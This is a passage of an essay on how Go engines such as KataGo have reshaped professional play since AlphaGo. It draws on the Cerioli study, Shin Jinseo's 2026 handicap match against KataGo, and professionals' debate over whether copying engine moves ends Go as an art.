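General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise in tension in professional games, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners create the most tension by starting fights everywhere and leaving weak groups behind. Professionals since 2016 create more tension than their predecessors, and nearly as much as Leela Zero, without playing like beginners.

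Cerioli and colleagues compared professionals' moves with those of a varied set of engines from computer tournaments. These engines tend to play far from the previous move, near the edge and away from enemy stones. Since 2016, professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three counts, which suggests that they haven't been copying the look of engine play. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned from engines how to coordinate the whole board and keep more of it unsettled.

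This is suggestive, but the tournament engines varied widely in strength and do not represent well the ones professionals study with. Leela Zero is a much better comparison, but it already placed its stones much as people did, so players had little to imitate in that respect. The result is stronger evidence against crude copying than against memorising particular sequences, which could also lead players into complicated positions.

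Cerioli and colleagues counted moves that lost at least three points while the game was still close. In games since 2016, professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves. Between moves 80 and 150, about 5–10% of their moves were errors, and the rate approached 15% towards the end. The tournament engines averaged about 2% throughout. Fatigue and lack of time probably contribute, but professionals clearly cannot rely on memorised engine moves in the middle of a game.

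## How other professionals answer, and how Lee's view has shifted

Lee's older brother, Lee Sang-hoon, still competes as a professional. In *Defeated by artificial intelligence, a legend in the board game Go warns* (Wakabayashi and Young, 2024), he says that professionals study how the algorithms work and are trying to close the gap, "but we are a long way away". Lee Sedol also thinks engines are far out of reach, but he concluded that there was no longer any point in competing.

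### Studying the blue spots

Shin Jinseo opens KataGo every morning. The program marks its recommended move with a blue spot on the screen, and he rearranges the stones to work out why it recommends that move. Before a match he spends most of his waking hours doing this, and he calls it "almost like an ascetic practice". Michelle Kim described his routine in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2026, and Griffin (2026) reprinted the article in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*.

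According to Jang, Lee said in September 2026 that players used to spend the day before a game resting or looking through game records, but now practise against engines until shortly before it starts.

Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, learned Go from her father, a professional player himself. She told Michelle Kim that she needed time "to abandon everything I had learned before", because engines showed that the intuition she had built over the years was wrong. She now studies the blue spots to develop a new intuition, which she says involves acquiring a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move.

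Her account makes it harder to separate imitation from understanding. A player with a good gut feeling can find strong moves in positions they have never studied, which someone who has only memorised moves cannot do. But that player may be no more able than the engine to explain those moves. Human masters have always known more about Go than they could put into words, but getting this kind of knowledge from an engine is new.

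Shin's nickname is "Shintelligence" because he plays so much like an engine. In a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, 37.5% of his moves matched AI's, against an average of 28.5% for all players. He admits to Michelle Kim that he has to follow AI's directions "to some extent". The figures don't show how much of the match comes from copying, since any very strong player's moves will tend to match an engine's.

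Shin told the Busan Ilbo on 22 July 2026 that AI is something to understand and not to imitate. In an interview that the Seoul Shinmun published on 3 August, he said that he uses engines to analyse opponents and find weaknesses, and that players must go beyond memorising the blue spots and work the moves out in their own way.

Shin was born in 2000 and turned professional at 12, so he had learned the game from people before AlphaGo appeared. He can compare how engines play with what they taught him. Players who have used engines since childhood may find it harder to say which way of playing is their own.

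### Shin's match against KataGo

Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, each with a two-stone handicap. He told the Busan Ilbo that he had chosen the handicap himself and still expected a hard match. He had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *South Korean Player Shin Jinseo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026).

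KataGo's unusual third move in the first game upset all of Shin's preparation. The Yangcheng Evening News's *The Third Human-Machine Go Match Begins* (2026) reported that he said afterwards he had even felt like asking to start again. He avoided fighting, and his lead slowly shrank. After a small mistake at move 90, he had to try to kill a group of white stones in the centre, and failed. He resigned after 245 moves, according to the Segye Ilbo.

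For the second game he prepared the "flying dagger", a long joseki that fills a large area early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked, but he came under such pressure in the middle game that he thought at one point he was losing. He won after almost five hours. Cheon (2026), in *Shin Jinseo Overcomes AI with Two Stones*, calls him the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, but notes the handicap.

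The third game was quieter. Shin took secure territory, attacked at move 80 and turned his strength at the top and in the centre into more territory, according to Guancha, a Chinese news site that drew on Yonhap's report. He told the Busan Ilbo that even before move 100 he had felt sure he would win.

The handicap was worth about 18.5 points at the start, so the final margins show how much of it he lost.

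| Game | Date | Result for Shin | Points lost from the initial lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Lost by resignation | – |
| 2 | 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | 7 |

Before the third game began, Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99%, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI Battle*. That estimate holds only if both players are as strong as an engine. Morse told Lantz that FineArt, a Chinese engine, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who have the same two-stone head start.

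If Shin's chance of winning each game had been only 10%, he would have won at least two of the three about 3% of the time. His chances were probably better than those of professionals in those casual games, where they have one minute a move. He had hours to think and had prepared for more than a month, according to a Financial News column. He is also far stronger than the average professional.

Morse believes the organisers also partly toned down KataGo's handicap mode for the match, which would help to explain the large margin in the third game. In this mode, KataGo plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is unlikely to answer correctly. It was trained for this by matching a version that examines many lines of play against one that examines few. The sponsors may make KataGo stronger next year.

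Morse doesn't believe that Shin could have stayed close in an even game without komi, although Morse's own calculation suggests it, since Shin lost only seven points in the third game. A player who is far ahead can give up a few points to avoid a dangerous fight, but in an even game those points would cost him the lead. Shin doesn't believe it either. He told the Busan Ilbo that he did not think he had beaten AI, only that he had learned the gap could be narrowed. He said that an even game was still too hard and that a person playing at their best would struggle to hold out.

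The match was good news about human strength, but it is much less informative about art. Morse says Shin played the flying dagger perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers to it. These memorised answers were an answer sheet in Lee's sense, and they helped Shin win.

Shin still made the decision to use the joseki. Morse explains that KataGo cannot allow for an opponent who has studied a sequence for years, so it evaluates the joseki as if the human had to work out every complication during the game. Shin, however, could take what he knew about KataGo into account. Lantz suggests that strategy had re-emerged at a higher level, in the choice of which kind of game to play against a particular machine.

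That seems right, and it took ingenuity. But Lee's complaint is about how players express their character, and Shin had to suppress much of his. Michelle Kim describes Shin's usual style as combative, yet he spent most of the match avoiding fights. Morse compares such a game to smoothing over problems as the board fills up. The late fighting in the second game is better evidence of creativity, because Shin had to find his own moves under pressure, but a player can do that in any hard game.

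Shin told the Seoul Shinmun that his comeback in the handicap match against an engine showed human creativity still mattered. He described his ambition in terms closer to Lee's when he told Michelle Kim that his Go can tell "a story that only a human can".

### What other professionals have lost and gained

Ke Jie shares Lee's complaint about imitation. In 2017, he surprised commentators by playing AlphaGo's corner invasion. Four years later, he told a Chinese news outlet that he felt the same way as the fans about seeing the same openings again and again. "It's very tiring and painful to watch," he said, in the translation Michelle Kim quotes.

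Ke's complaint carries particular weight because he had adopted AlphaGo's ideas early and was still competing. Game records also show that professionals had converged on a few corner sequences when he made it. But he was objecting to the sameness of the games, and players can grow bored with a fashion without believing that Go has stopped being an art.

Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean commentator, told Michelle Kim that nobody plays some fundamental moves players once considered common sense. This alone is no loss to art, since painters also abandon techniques. Lee's complaint would be stronger if players had given up old principles without gaining new ones, which Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, thinks has happened. She says even the best players haven't been able to deduce the general principles behind AI's moves, so they can copy the moves but haven't found a new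 paradigm for the game.

If Nam is right, even Shin finds it hard to follow his own advice to understand engines. A gut feeling like Kim Chae-young's may be the best most professionals can manage for now, but the difficulty may not be permanent. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and taught them to grandmasters through puzzles. The computer scientist Nicholas Tomlin, who has looked for similar concepts in AlphaGo Zero, told Michelle Kim that players have probably learned only a small part of what they could from Go engines.

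Kim Chae-young lost as much of her earlier learning as anyone, but she is glad of what replaced it. The strongest men seemed invincible to her until she analysed their games with an engine and saw their mistakes. "AI broke the psychological barrier," she said. In 2024 she won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League, in which she was the only woman.

Nam explains why women in particular may have benefited. Training used to mean studying under the top male players, and the most competitive games took place in male circles that women found hard to enter. An engine gives everyone a strong opponent at home. Choi Jeong, then the world's top female player, became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament in 2022, where she lost to Shin. Nam's explanation is plausible, but the success of two players can't prove that engines caused the change.

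It also suggests why professionals disagree about what AI took away. Lee was at the top of the old system, in which masters decided what counted as good play and young players learned by being near them. Kim and Choi had less access to that system. They could lose the same traditional knowledge as Lee and still gain overall, because engines made it possible to question the leading men's authority.

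Lee Chang-ho, the champion Lee Sedol looked up to in his youth, takes a position close to Shin's. The two Lees spoke together on 6 May 2026 at UNIST, where Lee Sedol now teaches. Lee Chang-ho said that a player can see an answer without understanding how to reach it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho*. He added that a person still has to make a good move their own after AI shows it to them. He accepts that there is an answer sheet, but thinks a player can do more than copy it.

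Fans seem to want human players, whatever those players learn from. Park says that games between engines are too complex for spectators to follow and too flawless to be thrilling. This favours human Go as entertainment and drama, and supports Shin's case for a story that only a human can tell. But spectators could enjoy the mistakes and comebacks just as much if the openings were all the same.

### Lee's statements in 2026

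Lee expressed both complaint and optimism in the February article, so his view has not simply moved from one to the other. He said that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art, but he also described every player's dream of a masterpiece, a brilliant and close game without mistakes. "Maybe AI can help us play a masterpiece," he told Michelle Kim. At UNIST in May, he said that what matters is whether a person can look at AI's answer and form new questions, which leaves the student much more to do than copy an answer.

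The Seoul Shinmun reported that in a July talk he said people set the direction and the philosophy, while AI has overwhelming ability within a limited area. In the same talk, he said AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest.

Michelle Kim, by contrast, writes that AI has narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their opening moves. Both may be right about different parts of the game. If everyone can memorise a good opening, a weaker player is less likely to fall behind in the first 50 moves, and the game depends more on the middle, where the better player's judgement counts. Engines may also have brought some women closer to the leading men while Shin pulled away from everyone else. Neither remark shows which effect is larger across the profession.

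At a conference in Seoul on 9 September, Lee said the difference between himself and Shin was "heaven and earth", and that he would now need a handicap to play Shin. Jang reported that Lee attributed this to the enormous progress of AI. Lee has been retired for almost seven years, so lack of practice must account for some of the gap. Still, it is a striking admission from a player who once expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0, and it means he thinks people have become much better at Go by studying with engines.

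At the same conference, he estimated that a top player need understand only about three of every ten AI moves. This rough figure implies that understanding separates the top players from the rest, as Shin and Lee Chang-ho would expect. But it also implies that a top player may not understand the other seven moves, and the answer-sheet complaint applies whenever the player uses one they don't understand.

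Lee then said that players had studied AI for several years, had come to understand it much better and had begun to play a distinctively human Go again. This is his most important qualification of his earlier complaint because it concerns how professionals play, not just how useful engines are. By saying "again", he also implies that they had stopped for a time, which partly supports the complaint.

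Only nine days earlier he had told Yeon that players in effect study from an answer sheet, and he is unlikely to have changed his mind in that time. The organisers of the September conference, a newspaper and the science ministry, had invited him to talk about coexistence with AI, which may have encouraged him to stress the hopeful part of his view. But that doesn't account for his specific claim about how professionals now play.

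The two statements are compatible if the first describes how players learn and the second describes what the best of them achieve afterwards. A student may begin by copying moves, come to understand some of them and eventually use the ideas in games that no engine has suggested. Lee described the process in roughly this order in September. This account would also fit his claim about the widening gap, because only some players would get beyond copying.

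This reading challenges his conclusion that Go is no longer an art, which in February he based on players copying their moves. If what the best players have learned now helps them play in a human way, that reason no longer applies to them, at least for much of the game. He could still make a milder complaint about training, that an art suffers when nearly everyone has to learn it from an answer sheet.

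The return of human Go would not give Lee back the role he wanted. Jang explains that return by saying that players now base their original games on new patterns from AI. On that account, people are inventing again, but they are building on discoveries that engines made first.
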